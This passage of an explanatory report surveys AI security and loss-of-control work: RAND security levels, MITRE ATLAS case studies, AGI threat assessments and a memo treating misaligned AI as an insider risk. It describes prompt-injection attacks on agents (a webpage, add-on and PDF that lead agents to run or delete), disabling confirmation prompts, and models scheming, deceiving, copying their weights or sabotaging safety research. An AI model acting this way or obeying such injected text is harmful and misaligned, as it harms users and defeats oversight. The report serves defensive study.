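Nevo and colleagues define SL1 to SL4 as systems that can "likely thwart" attackers at the corresponding level. They define SL5 more cautiously, as a system that someone could "plausibly" claim would stop most top-tier operations. In 2024 they wrote that no company could yet reach SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community.

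The experts disagreed even about what SL4 and SL5 would need. Their views ranged from thinking the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker to thinking no system could ever be a serious obstacle to an OC5 operation.

History supports the pessimists. Attackers have broken into American intelligence agencies, Google, Microsoft and Iran's nuclear program, all of which had invested heavily in security. National security experts told the researchers that the public never hears about the vast majority of the top state operations they know of, so the public record makes defenders look better than they are. A developer also cannot isolate a commercial model completely, because the model has to keep answering requests. Even a perfectly enforced security policy can have a flaw that nobody noticed.

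The optimists' best argument is that a company can give up convenience for security. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a site for running models with strictly separated systems, one-way data links, and mathematically verified protocols between its parts. RAND's researchers think companies could build such a site today with proven technology. But it would have limited connectivity and fixed software, and few people could enter, so the researchers recommend it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. This is consistent with the earlier pessimism, which was mainly about models connected to the internet, because a sealed site with a few users may be defensible long before a popular chatbot is.

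Outsiders can't settle this dispute, because the evidence about top-priority operations is mostly secret. But SL4 would be valuable even if SL5 turned out to be impossible. If standard operations stopped working, a state would have to use one of its few top-priority operations to steal a model and give up another target.

### From a scale to an industry standard

AI companies already had a use for such a scale when it appeared. In 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI had published safety frameworks that tied stronger protections to more dangerous capabilities. Such frameworks often named the attackers a company should be able to stop, but Nevo and colleagues noted that the frameworks lacked concrete security plans. The levels listed security measures for each kind of attacker.

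RAND does not certify companies, so a company that says it has reached SL3 is giving its own assessment. Companies may also replace a listed measure with something they consider equivalent. The level is therefore most useful to officials as a starting point for questions, such as how many people have access to the weights or whether outside testers have tried to steal them.

Industry's most ambitious use of the scale so far is a draft standard for the top level. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, brought together about 100 engineers and security specialists from AI companies, data center providers and government to work on it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the group's first version, dated March 2026 and published in May. It acknowledges OpenAI's chief information security officer, a deputy chief at Anthropic and a former cybersecurity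 director of the National Security Agency, with the caveat that contributors do not necessarily endorse all of it.

The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. It is mainly thinking of a company close to fully automating its AI research, whose models would be extremely attractive to foreign states. The first version covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting.

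Under the draft, a company would do its most sensitive work on a network with no outside connections. Within this network, "weight enclaves" would hold the most important models. Each enclave would sit in a single building, with a physical limit on how fast data could leave. Larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted storage devices. The limit could make it impossible to train one model across several sites, which the draft acknowledges is an unsolved problem. The rooms would have shielding against stray radio signals, and at least two people with the highest clearance would always have to be present.

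The draft also translates government security rules for AI companies. Thiergart and colleagues wrote it as a supplement to the main US government catalogue of security controls, and took many of the building requirements from the rules for rooms where intelligence agencies handle secrets. They replaced "classified information" with "SL5-protected information", government clearances with a private vetting scheme, and the government's approval of each facility with approval by the company's own security chief. Security officers will find most of this familiar. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether private vetting can stop a foreign intelligence service, because companies lack the government's powers and information.

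They also don't know whether anyone can reliably detect malicious material hidden in training data, or whether long-distance links can be secured against the most capable states. Commercial AI chips still have security gaps that could take manufacturers years to close. So in 2026, companies could prepare for SL5 but couldn't reach it just by buying equipment.

### Why know-how is harder to guard than a file

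In July 2026, RAND extended the scale to algorithmic insights, which *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) defines as techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. A thief who learns how a company trains its models can reuse the method, whereas stolen weights provide only one model. From 2012 to 2023, algorithmic improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A country with fewer chips could partly make up for the shortage by stealing the best methods.

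But a method is only useful to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it. Many methods also lose their value within months, however strong the security is, because other researchers discover them independently or find something better.

The researchers consulted 20 experts, ten of whom attended a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and listed 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories. Six are new, including questions that draw an employee into saying too much, recruitment of former employees, and looking over someone's shoulder at a screen. They also proposed five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5), which use the same attacker classes and add to the protections for weights. A company can, for example, choose SL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its methods.

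Know-how is hard to protect because it is small and spreads through ordinary work. Limits on outgoing data might protect a one-terabyte file, but they are useless against an idea that fits into a few sentences. Researchers need to discuss their methods in order to improve them, so the same idea may exist in code, slides, chat messages and the memories of dozens of people. According to workshop participants, even some of the most important ideas in AI could have leaked in a conversation at a party. The experts rated some attacks as feasible even for amateurs, because these attacks rely on mistakes such as exposed passwords.

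Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend compartmentalization as the main defense, which means dividing knowledge so that few people know all of it. At ISL2, teams informally share sensitive research only with those that need it. ISL3 adds formal compartments with lists of authorized people, document labels and monitoring for unusual staff behavior. At ISL4 each compartment has its own encryption, and the company restricts foreign travel and reviews what employees publish. At ISL5 nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments, remote work on the protected methods ends, and staff may have to live on site.

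Such rules would make research much harder, since progress often comes from combining ideas from different teams. Experts from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that shielded rooms and soundproofing were worth the money, while most of those from intelligence agencies considered them essential against hostile states. The experts disagreed much less about ISL1 and ISL2, which consist mostly of good practice that many frontier developers may already follow.

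Secrecy also has a downside for safety. The researchers cite reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgments of a model's answers guide its training, as an example of a valuable insight, and note that it makes models both more useful and better aligned. If its inventors had kept it secret, other companies would have found it harder to make their models follow people's wishes. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on which methods companies should share.

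### Misaligned models, open weights and the developer itself

The scale works very well for communicating concerns about theft, but much less well for other AI safety concerns. An engineer, a company director and a defense official can all use "SL4" to mean protection against a standard state operation and argue about the same list of measures.

Some of the measures would also help against a misaligned model. A limit on outgoing data slows down both a spy and a model that tries to copy itself elsewhere. At SL4, RAND recommends testing the barriers with software, placed next to the weights, that tries to replicate itself and contact the internet. Thiergart and colleagues treat misaligned models as a kind of insider threat, but their first version contains no measures designed specifically for such models.

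This gap is serious because the draft is meant for companies with automated AI research, where models would write and run their own experiments inside the protected network. Under the draft, some of that code could run in confined environments without full human review. A misaligned model could quietly sabotage safety research or influence its successor's training without trying to leave the network, so stronger security at the network's boundary would not stop it.

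The levels also don't apply to models whose developers publish the weights. Nevo and colleagues exclude these because guarding a file is pointless when anyone can download it. They say only that developers should consider the risks before releasing a model. A company could therefore protect a model at SL4 for a year and then publish it without breaking any rule on the list. The scale is also less useful if a rival has already released a model with similar abilities.

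The levels assume that the developer is the rightful user of the model and that the danger comes from someone else. Better security gives a company's leaders firmer control over a powerful system, whatever they plan to do with it. SL4 includes instructions for reporting illegitimate access to the weights, if necessary to the FBI when a senior executive is involved, but these don't cover an executive who is fully authorized to use the model and does so for a bad purpose. ISL2 calls for whistleblower protection, which could help employees who notice such misuse. At ISL4, however, the company also reviews employees' publications and controls what they post on social media, which could make it harder for them to warn anyone outside.

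## MITRE ATLAS and the description of AI risk as attack

RAND organized its security levels around who might attack an AI company and how much the attacker could spend. MITRE's ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems) is a public catalogue of the methods attackers use against AI systems. A security team can use it to plan defenses, test its own systems or describe an attack in terms other teams will recognize. MITRE took the format from ATT&CK, its older catalogue of how hackers break into ordinary computer networks.

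### The ATT&CK format

A hacker can switch to a new server or alter a malicious file within minutes, so a defender who only blocks known servers and files will always be behind. Hackers' methods change more slowly, because most intruders still need to get a password, move from one machine to another and copy data out, and there are only so many ways to do each.

ATT&CK describes how attackers behave. A tactic is the attacker's goal at one stage of a break-in, such as stealing passwords. A technique is a method of reaching that goal, such as recording what someone types. MITRE arranges them in a matrix, with a column for each tactic and its techniques underneath, and gives every entry a number. Two companies that have suffered the same kind of attack can then compare their experiences without first agreeing on terms.

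The part of ATT&CK that covers company networks had 15 tactics and 227 techniques in October 2026, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). It also described 178 groups of hackers and 57 of their campaigns, which supports MITRE's (2026) description of ATT&CK as "grounded in real-world observations".

### What ATLAS adds for AI

The July 2026 data file for MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) lists 16 tactics. Fourteen correspond to ATT&CK tactics, and the other two are specific to AI. AI Model Access covers ways of reaching a model, from using a product that contains it to knowing everything about its internals. AI Attack Staging covers preparations such as corrupting a model's training data or training a stand-in model to practice on.

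These tactics cover 101 techniques and 77 narrower sub-techniques. The file also has 37 mitigations, or defenses, and MITRE explains how each one hinders particular techniques. In one mitigation, a company requires a person to approve the actions of an AI agent, a system that acts for its user by sending email, running commands or using other software. The file also includes 68 case studies, which break attacks into steps and assign each step to a tactic and a technique.

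Since September 2025 each technique has also had a maturity grade, which MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines as the level of evidence behind its use. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. "Demonstrated" means testers have made it work against a realistic system, and "realized" means an attacker has used it in a real incident.

ATT&CK and ATLAS don't always change together. In April 2026 MITRE split ATT&CK's Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment (*Updates*, 2026), but the July version of ATLAS still had the old tactic. A team that uses both has to translate between them.

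### One case, step by step

In February 2026, Anthropic reported that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had trained their models on answers from Anthropic's model, Claude. This technique, called distillation, can transfer many of a model's abilities without copying its weights. MITRE describes the campaigns in seven steps.

| Step | Tactic | What happened |
|---|---|---|
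| 1 | Resource Development | The companies arranged access to Claude |
| 2 | Resource Development | They generated large sets of prompts designed to draw out its abilities |
| 3 | AI Model Access | They reached Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts |
| 4 | Exfiltration | They sent over 16 million queries and trained models on the answers |
| 5 | Impact | They gained abilities at a fraction of the usual cost |
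| 6 | Impact | Others could use the new models, which lack Claude's safeguards, for hacking or surveillance |
| 7 | Impact | Users of the new models could receive harmful answers |

Twelve of the 16 tactics do not appear in the table. By this account, the companies did not run malicious code, steal passwords or move through Anthropic's internal network. The matrix makes it easy to see that a security team watching only for intruders would have missed the whole campaign.

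The steps can also help a team decide where to intervene. For this technique, MITRE advises simulating such an extraction and then tightening identity checks, query limits, output restrictions and monitoring. Sixteen million queries from 24,000 accounts average only about 670 per account, which a busy customer could easily send, so limiting each account would probably achieve less than looking for large groups of accounts that ask similar questions.

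The case study has weaknesses as evidence. It relies on a report by Anthropic, which was the target and competes with the three companies. The case study's last two steps describe harm that might follow, but they are written in the same form as the steps that Anthropic says took place. The case study also has no measure of how good the resulting models were. RAND's researchers gave even the most capable states only a 40 to 60 percent chance of success with this method, and ATLAS has no comparable estimates.

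### Who writes the entries

Anyone can propose an entry to ATLAS, but much of its recent growth has come through MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research partnership with companies and other organizations. The center's *2025 Impact Report* counts more than 50 members and data contributors. In 2024 the center set up the Secure AI project to expand ATLAS.

In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) say the project helped develop or update more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, over 10 mitigations and over 20 case studies. They thank 16 companies, including Microsoft, the security company CrowdStrike, Siemens and five banks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are not on the list. Most of the 16 use AI systems or protect customers who do, which may be one reason so many case studies are about office assistants and coding tools.

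The project also built a new way to submit entries and moved ATLAS to monthly releases in 2026. ATLAS had 33 case studies in September 2025, so the total more than doubled in ten months. Roughly half of the 35 new cases involve AI agents or the tools they use.

MITRE also began to publish rapid reports on new threats. The first, by MITRE (2026), was about OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own devices and connect to their messages and accounts. It came out on February 9, six days after the last of the four cases it covers:

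- A researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the internet. Some exposed passwords and keys for other services.
- The same researcher published an add-on with hidden instructions that made the agent run a command on the user's computer.
- The security company DepthFirst showed that one click on a malicious link could turn off the agent's requests for confirmation and give an attacker control of the computer.
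- Another security company, HiddenLayer, hid instructions in a webpage. An agent that read the page would then keep taking orders from a remote server.

The last case is prompt injection, in which an attacker places text where a model will read it and the model follows it as an instruction. MITRE's analysts drew all four attacks as one graph and looked for steps that recurred. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) calls these "chokepoint" techniques, because a defense at such a step can block several attacks at once. Among the most common were prompt injection, the use of the agent's own tools, and changes to the agent's settings.

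The investigation produced seven new techniques, but because it was done quickly, some mitigations were missing. For three of the techniques in the report's table, including escape from the agent's protected environment onto the user's computer, MITRE listed the mitigation only as still under investigation. The report also mentions more than 4,000 downloads of the poisoned add-on within an hour, but the researcher apparently inflated that number by exploiting flaws in the download site. The case study in MITRE's data file records only 16 different users running the add-on in the first eight hours.

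ATLAS also supports MITRE's work on AI assurance, which means checking that an AI system is safe and reliable enough for its intended use. In 2020, MITRE's own red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, fooled a commercial face identification service with a physical disguise or object. The exercise became a case study. The Secure AI project has since written software that imitates attacks on company chatbots, so that defenders can practice against them. Cunningham and Dotter write that MITRE plans to release it publicly. MITRE also runs a database where organizations can report AI incidents, including ones still in progress.

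### Evidence, ranking and coverage

ATLAS has much less evidence of real attacks than ATT&CK. MITRE labels 50 of the 68 case studies as exercises, in which researchers or a company's own testers showed that an attack was possible. All four OpenClaw cases are exercises, even though the rapid report calls them "critical incidents". The other 18 case studies are incidents, but some did little or no damage. In one, malware contained a prompt injection that failed against every model researchers tried it on. In another, someone slipped destructive instructions into an Amazon coding assistant, but a syntax error kept them from running.

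Attackers who succeeded often used simple methods. One man got past an automated identity check by wearing the same wig in his selfies as in the photos on his fake licenses, and received at least $3.4 million in unemployment benefits. In another incident, the makers of fake websites altered company logos by hand and fooled an image classifier, though other parts of the detection system caught the sites. MITRE's entry cites a paper titled *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. The title refers to the calculations behind many attacks in the research literature.

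Including exercises still makes sense. In 2025 researchers found that a single email could make Microsoft's office assistant leak a company's data, even if nobody opened the email. Microsoft fixed the flaw, and there was no evidence that anyone had exploited it. A catalogue limited to attacks with known victims would have left this out. But most of ATLAS is evidence of what can be done to AI systems, and only a small part is evidence of what criminals and spies are doing.

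Secret attacks are harder for ATLAS to document. None of its 68 case studies describes a government stealing the weights of a frontier model, but this is weak evidence that no such theft has occurred, since most top state operations stay secret. RAND could fill some of these gaps with expert testimony, but ATLAS depends more heavily on what researchers and victims choose to publish.

ATLAS also does not rank risks. The matrix lists both reading a company's technical blog and taking over its AI agent, without showing that the second is far more serious. The maturity grades measure the evidence for a technique, not how dangerous it is. MITRE's OpenClaw report nevertheless uses maturity "as a proxy for real-world likelihood". This is doubtful when the evidence is four demonstrations by security researchers, because researchers choose attacks that are new and interesting rather than the profitable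 ones that criminals choose.

It makes sense to leave the ranking to users because the severity of an attack depends on the system. Prompt injection is a nuisance in a chatbot that can only talk, but it could be a disaster in an agent with access to a bank account. In its guidance for red teams, MITRE tells them to rank threats by likelihood and severity for their own system. A large bank with a specialist team can do this, but a small agency gets 101 techniques and little help in deciding which to deal with first.

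A long list of techniques can also lead people to count how many they have covered. *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), by the consulting company Thoughtworks, recommends ATLAS for threat modeling partly because teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook risks or reduce security to a "checkbox exercise", but a matrix can become a checklist too. The MITRE center that employs Sundar found this with ATT&CK in a case study of the hacking group Volt Typhoon. Defenders could cover a high share of techniques and still have gaps, because attackers can carry out the same technique in several ways and a defense may detect only some of them.

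### Faults without an attacker

All 16 tactic descriptions in MITRE's ATLAS file begin with "The adversary is", followed by what the adversary is trying to do. The case studies name an actor and a target. This format suits theft and sabotage very well, as well as misuse in which someone must first break through a model's safeguards. It is much less suited to a system that goes wrong by itself.

In 2024, for example, HiddenLayer's researchers hid instructions in a PDF file. When a user asked a Claude agent to work with the file, the agent ran a command to delete the user's data. ATLAS can describe this in detail, including how the attacker prepared the text, how it reached the agent and which tool deleted the data. Suppose instead that an agent deletes the same data because it has wrongly concluded that this is the best way to finish its task. The user loses just as much, but there is no attacker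 to trace. An investigator who starts by asking how the intruder got in will waste time and may never ask why the agent thought deletion was acceptable.

ATLAS includes some faults, but only when an attacker can exploit them. For example, language models sometimes confidently recommend software packages that do not exist. MITRE has a case study on this error because a criminal could publish malware under one of the invented names.

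ATLAS also lists alignment as a mitigation. MITRE defines it as training that guides a model's output toward human values, goals or ethical principles. For agents, it includes staying within the scope of the task and serving the goals of the organization and the user. MITRE advises companies to test for it continually and warns that later training can undo it. ATLAS treats alignment as one of 37 defenses against attackers, whereas many AI safety researchers worry that a failure of alignment would itself be the danger.

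Many of the other mitigations, such as strict permissions, human approval for serious actions, logs and limits on how long an agent can run, help limit the harm an agent can do, whether it is following a criminal's instructions or its own bad judgment. A company that used them to defend its agents against prompt injection would also be safer from accidents. An analyst could also treat the model itself as the adversary, as an insider threat. Some researchers have used the format of tactics and techniques to describe misbehaving models this way. The format can record what such a model might do, such as copying its weights or disabling a monitor, but it offers little help in understanding how training gave the model those aims or how to train a better one.

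MITRE can reasonably answer that a catalogue of attacks need not cover everything, and that the word "adversarial" is in ATLAS's full name. If MITRE added every way AI can fail, the entries would become vaguer and ATLAS would lose some of the close fit with ATT&CK that makes it easy for security teams to adopt.

ATLAS works as long as people use it for attacks, but some organizations may treat it as a complete list of AI risks. Such an organization will have an ID number, a set of defenses and perhaps a ready-made test for each kind of attack, but nothing comparable for misalignment. Its managers will therefore find it easier to assign staff and money to defending against attacks. They also need a separate assessment of how the system could fail without an attacker, and nothing in ATLAS reminds them to make one.

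## Threat assessments of misuse and loss of control

A threat assessment can cover failures that ATLAS leaves out, because its writers can start from what might go wrong, whether or not there is an attacker. RAND began assessing AGI in this way in December 2023. Mitre and Predd write in *On the Geopolitics of AGI* that the work addresses how the US government should respond if AGI emerges. They do not claim to know when or whether it will, but they argue that the possibility is credible enough to make having no plan an unacceptable risk for the government.

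### Five problems for national security

In February 2025 Jim Mitre (no connection with MITRE) and Joel Predd published a short paper that sorted the possible consequences of AGI into five problems. The next month Mitre presented them to the cybersecurity subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025).

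| Problem | What might happen |
|---|---|
| Wonder weapons | One country suddenly gets a decisive weapon, such as a cyberattack that leaves the enemy unable to hit back |
| Systemic shifts | The balance of power changes as countries adopt AGI at different speeds |
| Empowered nonexperts | AGI coaches people without training in how to make dangerous weapons |
| Artificial entities | AGI acts on its own in the world, perhaps against its designers' intentions |
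| Instability | The race for AGI leads to miscalculation, arms buildups or a preemptive attack |

Mitre put loss of control in the category of artificial entities. It described an AGI that breaks out of its restricted environment and acts across the internet. In the extreme case, the AGI's objectives give it a reason to resist being turned off. On this last point, Mitre cited 2023 Senate testimony by Yoshua Bengio, one of the world's most cited AI researchers. A concern from the research community thus reached a defense committee as part of a list of problems, most of which the senators already knew how to discuss.

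The list includes loss of control, but puts it after wonder weapons and systemic shifts, which are about which country gains power. The Washington Times (2025) opened its story on the hearing with RAND's warning about wonder weapons. A senator who remembered only that warning might well conclude that the United States should hurry. Mitre has also stressed that progress on one problem can make another worse, according to NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). For example, a government that rushes to get a decisive cyberweapon first has less time to check whether the system will obey it, and gives its rivals more reason to panic.

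Mitre and Predd's method is mostly conceptual. They reason from possible capabilities and the history of military technology. The testimony has no probabilities and no ranking by severity. Mitre offered the five problems as a rubric for judging whether the next National Defense Strategy was ready for AGI. The list suits that purpose, but an official can't use it to decide how much money or attention each problem deserves.

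RAND researchers have since given loss of control more attention. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) treats it as an emergency that governments should plan for. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) ranks human control equally with the rivalry between states. It names two interdependent conditions for benefiting from AI: people must keep meaningful agency, and the competing powers must be stable enough to make that possible.

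### Could AI kill everyone?

Another RAND team asked whether it was physically possible for AI to cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, the RAND scientist who proposed the project, described it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team (a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician) tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. It ignored whether an AI would want to kill people and considered only whether it could succeed. A catastrophe that left survivors able to rebuild did not count as extinction.

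The resulting report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, came out in May 2025 and covers nuclear war, engineered pathogens and deliberate heating of the planet. The team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, even if it could launch all of the world's 12,000-plus warheads. There are too many people, spread too widely, and too few warheads to irradiate all the farmland.

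The researchers could not rule out extinction through disease, but thought it would be very hard to cause. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. The AI would therefore have to find and kill communities that had isolated themselves, after the people who maintained its power supply and data centers had died.

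RAND's researchers worried most about heating of the planet. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and a few hundred megatons could make the earth uninhabitable. The report calls this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), though the researchers found it unclear how AI would be instrumental in causing it.

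In all three scenarios, an AI would need the objective of causing extinction, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people, and the ability to keep running without them. Vermeer's team concluded that extinction would not happen by accident, but that someone might build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

This result is more worrying than the headlines suggested. The team looked for a single counterexample and found one candidate and one scenario it couldn't exclude. It expressed confidence about difficulty but didn't give a probability.

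The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, argued in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that the team should have studied how an AI could take control rather than how it could kill everyone. Conquerors seldom kill everyone. For example, the Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01 percent of the Dutch population. The nonprofit argued that an AI that had taken control in a similar way could cause extinction later, by any means and without time pressure. It also doubted that researchers could list the methods available to something much more intelligent than they are.

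One reader fairly replied that RAND had deliberately limited the study to ways of killing everyone. But loss of control is the event that most AI safety researchers fear, and a study of extinction is of little use for estimating how likely it is. The Rotterdam comparison also has a weakness, because the Dutch surrendered to an army that had already invaded and could bomb more cities. An AI would need its own means of coercion, or people willing to supply them, so it would still need at least control over physical systems and the ability to persuade people, two of the four capabilities on RAND's list.

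Vermeer also argued against stopping AI development as a precaution, saying that this makes sense only for people who care little about the benefits. But someone who cares a lot about the benefits could still accept a delay of several years if it made disaster much less likely. Vermeer recommended reducing nuclear weapons, limiting the worst greenhouse gases, improving pandemic surveillance and doing more research on AI safety, all of which would help whatever the source of the danger.

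### The biological red-team study

RAND had already run an experiment on a much narrower question, whether a chatbot helps people plan a biological attack. Christopher Mouton, Caleb Lucas and Ella Guest published the results in January 2024 as *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*. They tested models from 2023, so the findings don't describe current models.

The main comparison used 12 teams of three people playing attackers. The researchers wrote four fictional scenarios and gave each to three teams. One of the three could use only the internet, and the other two also had a large language model. Each team had seven weeks to write a plan, with at most 80 hours of work per person. Experts in biology and security then scored the plans for feasibility. Their scores showed no statistically significant difference between plans written with a model and plans written without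 one.

The experiment compared eight teams that used a model with four that did not, so it could detect only a very large effect. In a simple test, the two groups' average scores would have to differ by about 1.4 standard deviations (a measure of how much the scores vary) for the difference to be significant. A model could therefore have helped noticeably without producing a significant result. The study also covered only planning, so it did not test whether a model helps someone in a laboratory. The researchers noted that they had not measured how far the models were from being useful, and advised repeating such tests as AI improved.

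The result was still valuable because the researchers compared people who had a model with people who had only the internet. Many earlier demonstrations had shown only that a chatbot would produce alarming text, some of which anyone could find with a search engine. The finding was also unwelcome to people who wanted to raise the alarm, so it bears on whether RAND is independent of its donors.

A later RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), reached a more worrying conclusion. Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey argued that safety tests had underestimated the danger by assuming that weapons work depends on skills nobody can put into words. They reported that three models from 2024 could give accurate guidance for a demanding laboratory process. This was a different kind of evidence, since they judged the quality of the guidance and did not watch novices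 follow it. The two findings are compatible because models improved quickly between them and because good instructions do not guarantee that a beginner can carry them out. By 2026 RAND took the possibility seriously enough to build a crisis exercise around it, which *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes.

### A game-theory model of the race

Instability, the last of Mitre and Predd's problems, can be studied with game theory, an older RAND method. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race between the United States and China as a series of games, starting with the prisoner's dilemma, a thought experiment that RAND developed in the 1950s (*The Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, RAND, 2025). Each country chooses whether to cooperate or to sabotage the other's progress. The payoffs below are illustrative,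 not Root's, with the American payoff first in each pair.

| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **United States cooperates** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **United States sabotages** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China cooperates, the United States gets 4 points by sabotaging and 3 by cooperating. If China sabotages, the United States gets 2 by sabotaging and 1 by cooperating. Sabotage is one point better either way, and the same is true for China. Both therefore choose sabotage and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both cooperated. Root's single-round game has the same structure. Mutual cooperation brings the most economic growth, but mutual sabotage is the equilibrium, the outcome in which neither side gains by changing its choice alone.

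In textbook games, repetition can make cooperation stable. Suppose each country cooperates until the other cheats and then never cooperates again. A country that cheats gains one point in that round and loses one point in every later round. If a point in the next round is worth δ points now, the later losses add up to δ/(1 − δ), so cooperation is stable when δ is at least one half.

If a wonder weapon raised the payoff for sabotaging a cooperative rival from 4 points to 10, the one-time gain would be 7, and δ would have to be at least seven eighths for cooperation to last. If the winner could never suffer retaliation, the threat of it would not deter anyone. Root finds that repeated play, wonder weapons and the possibility of a preemptive strike each make the competition worse. Repetition probably does so because a lead in one round carries over into the next.

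Root then adds risks that grow over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of dangerous models. These could create the conditions for cooperation. In the illustrative game, suppose that each country that chooses sabotage adds a probability *p* of a disaster that costs both countries *D* points. Sabotage still brings one extra point, but it now also costs *p* × *D*. Cooperation becomes the better choice for both when

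*p* × *D* > 1.

Cooperation is stable when sabotage would do a country more expected harm than the advantage it would gain. If sabotage adds a 1 percent chance of disaster, for instance, each side has to lose more than 100 points in the disaster. Both governments also have to believe that the expected harm outweighs the advantage, because a government that thinks the risk is tiny will still choose sabotage.

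*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a different model and reaches the much bleaker conclusion that the size of the disaster has no effect on the decision to race. In a nuclear standoff, a country that waits survives because its rival fears retaliation, so a more destructive war makes both sides more cautious. In the paper's model of an AGI race, the leader dominates completely and nobody can retaliate. Waiting does not reduce the chance of catastrophe, because the rival will run the same risk. In terms of the game above, *p* is zero, so *p* times *D* is zero however large *D* is.

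The disagreement is therefore about what restraint achieves. A pause by the leader achieves nothing if an equally reckless rival takes the lead. But if the pause gives both countries time to make their systems safer, or persuades the rival to slow down too, *p* is above zero and the size of the disaster matters a great deal. Neither model can settle this, because both assume their payoffs. Root's game also has only two players, although private companies do most of the racing. Officials can best use the models to identify which belief a policy depends on.

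### Misaligned AI as an insider

In 2026, organizations outside the defense research centers tried to make loss of control concrete for security agencies. Apollo Research, a British organization that tests frontier models for deceptive behavior, had published a report for policymakers on degrees of loss of control (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025). Its next attempt, a short memo titled *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), uses a concept every agency already has, insider risk. The memo argues that the government should treat a model on its networks the way it treats an employee who might betray it.

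Pistillo and colleagues base their argument on the government's definition, under which an insider has authorized access to information, networks or other resources and takes actions that can damage national security. The official definitions also cover people who do harm by accident, so intent is not required, and Pistillo and colleagues can avoid a long dispute about whether a model can want anything.

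Models now have that access. According to the memo, they run on the Pentagon's classified networks, and the department's AI platform, GenAI.mil, has reached more than 1.3 million users. Staff can use it to build agents that work with some of the department's most sensitive unclassified data.

Pistillo and colleagues rely mostly on laboratory tests for evidence of the harmful actions, and they match each behavior to a category that security officers know. Secretly reporting information to outsiders would be a leak, tampering with a task would be sabotage, and a model copying its own weights elsewhere could be theft. They acknowledge that tests designed to provoke these behaviors do not prove that models will act this way in ordinary use, but they point to a few anomalies outside the laboratory.

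Their main practical finding is that most of the government's insider-risk policies refer to "a person" or "personnel", so a program that monitors employees may not cover an AI model that reads the same files. They recommend testing models under realistic, hostile conditions, monitoring them continuously, and adding controls that would prevent harm even if the tests and monitoring failed. Apollo's business is testing models, so the first recommendation favors its own work, but it is hard to see how an agency could do without such tests.

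The memo ends with the promise that these measures will help America "accelerate its most critical strategic advantages", which may make it more welcome at the Pentagon. The memo also presents misalignment as a manageable obstacle to wider use, and an agency could conclude from it that a monitored model is safe to deploy almost anywhere.

### Warning levels and escaped agents

IST, the Bay Area nonprofit, instead borrowed a method called indications and warning from intelligence work. Analysts list in advance the signs that would precede a surprise attack, such as troops leaving their barracks, and then watch for them. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) apply this method to AI in *AI Loss of Control Risk*. They held four closed meetings with AI companies, safety researchers and policy experts in 2025, interviewed specialists and ran two crisis exercises.

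The seven proposed indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorized acquisition of resources, pursuit of unintended goals in new situations, and gradual drift in behavior. An indicator is a sign that analysts expect in theory, and an indication is evidence that the sign has occurred. Analysts then use these indications to determine a warning level.

| Level | Evidence |
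|---|---|
| 0 | Normal operation |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls fundamentally compromised, corrections ineffective and harm at scale |

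Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that all seven indicators have appeared in experiments or real use, but that hard evidence of AI's potential for loss of control does not yet exist. Both statements can be true, because a model that lies in a test is far from being one that nobody can stop. But their evidence includes models that write insecure code, which is usually an ordinary quality problem. Counting it makes the total look more alarming and the category less useful.

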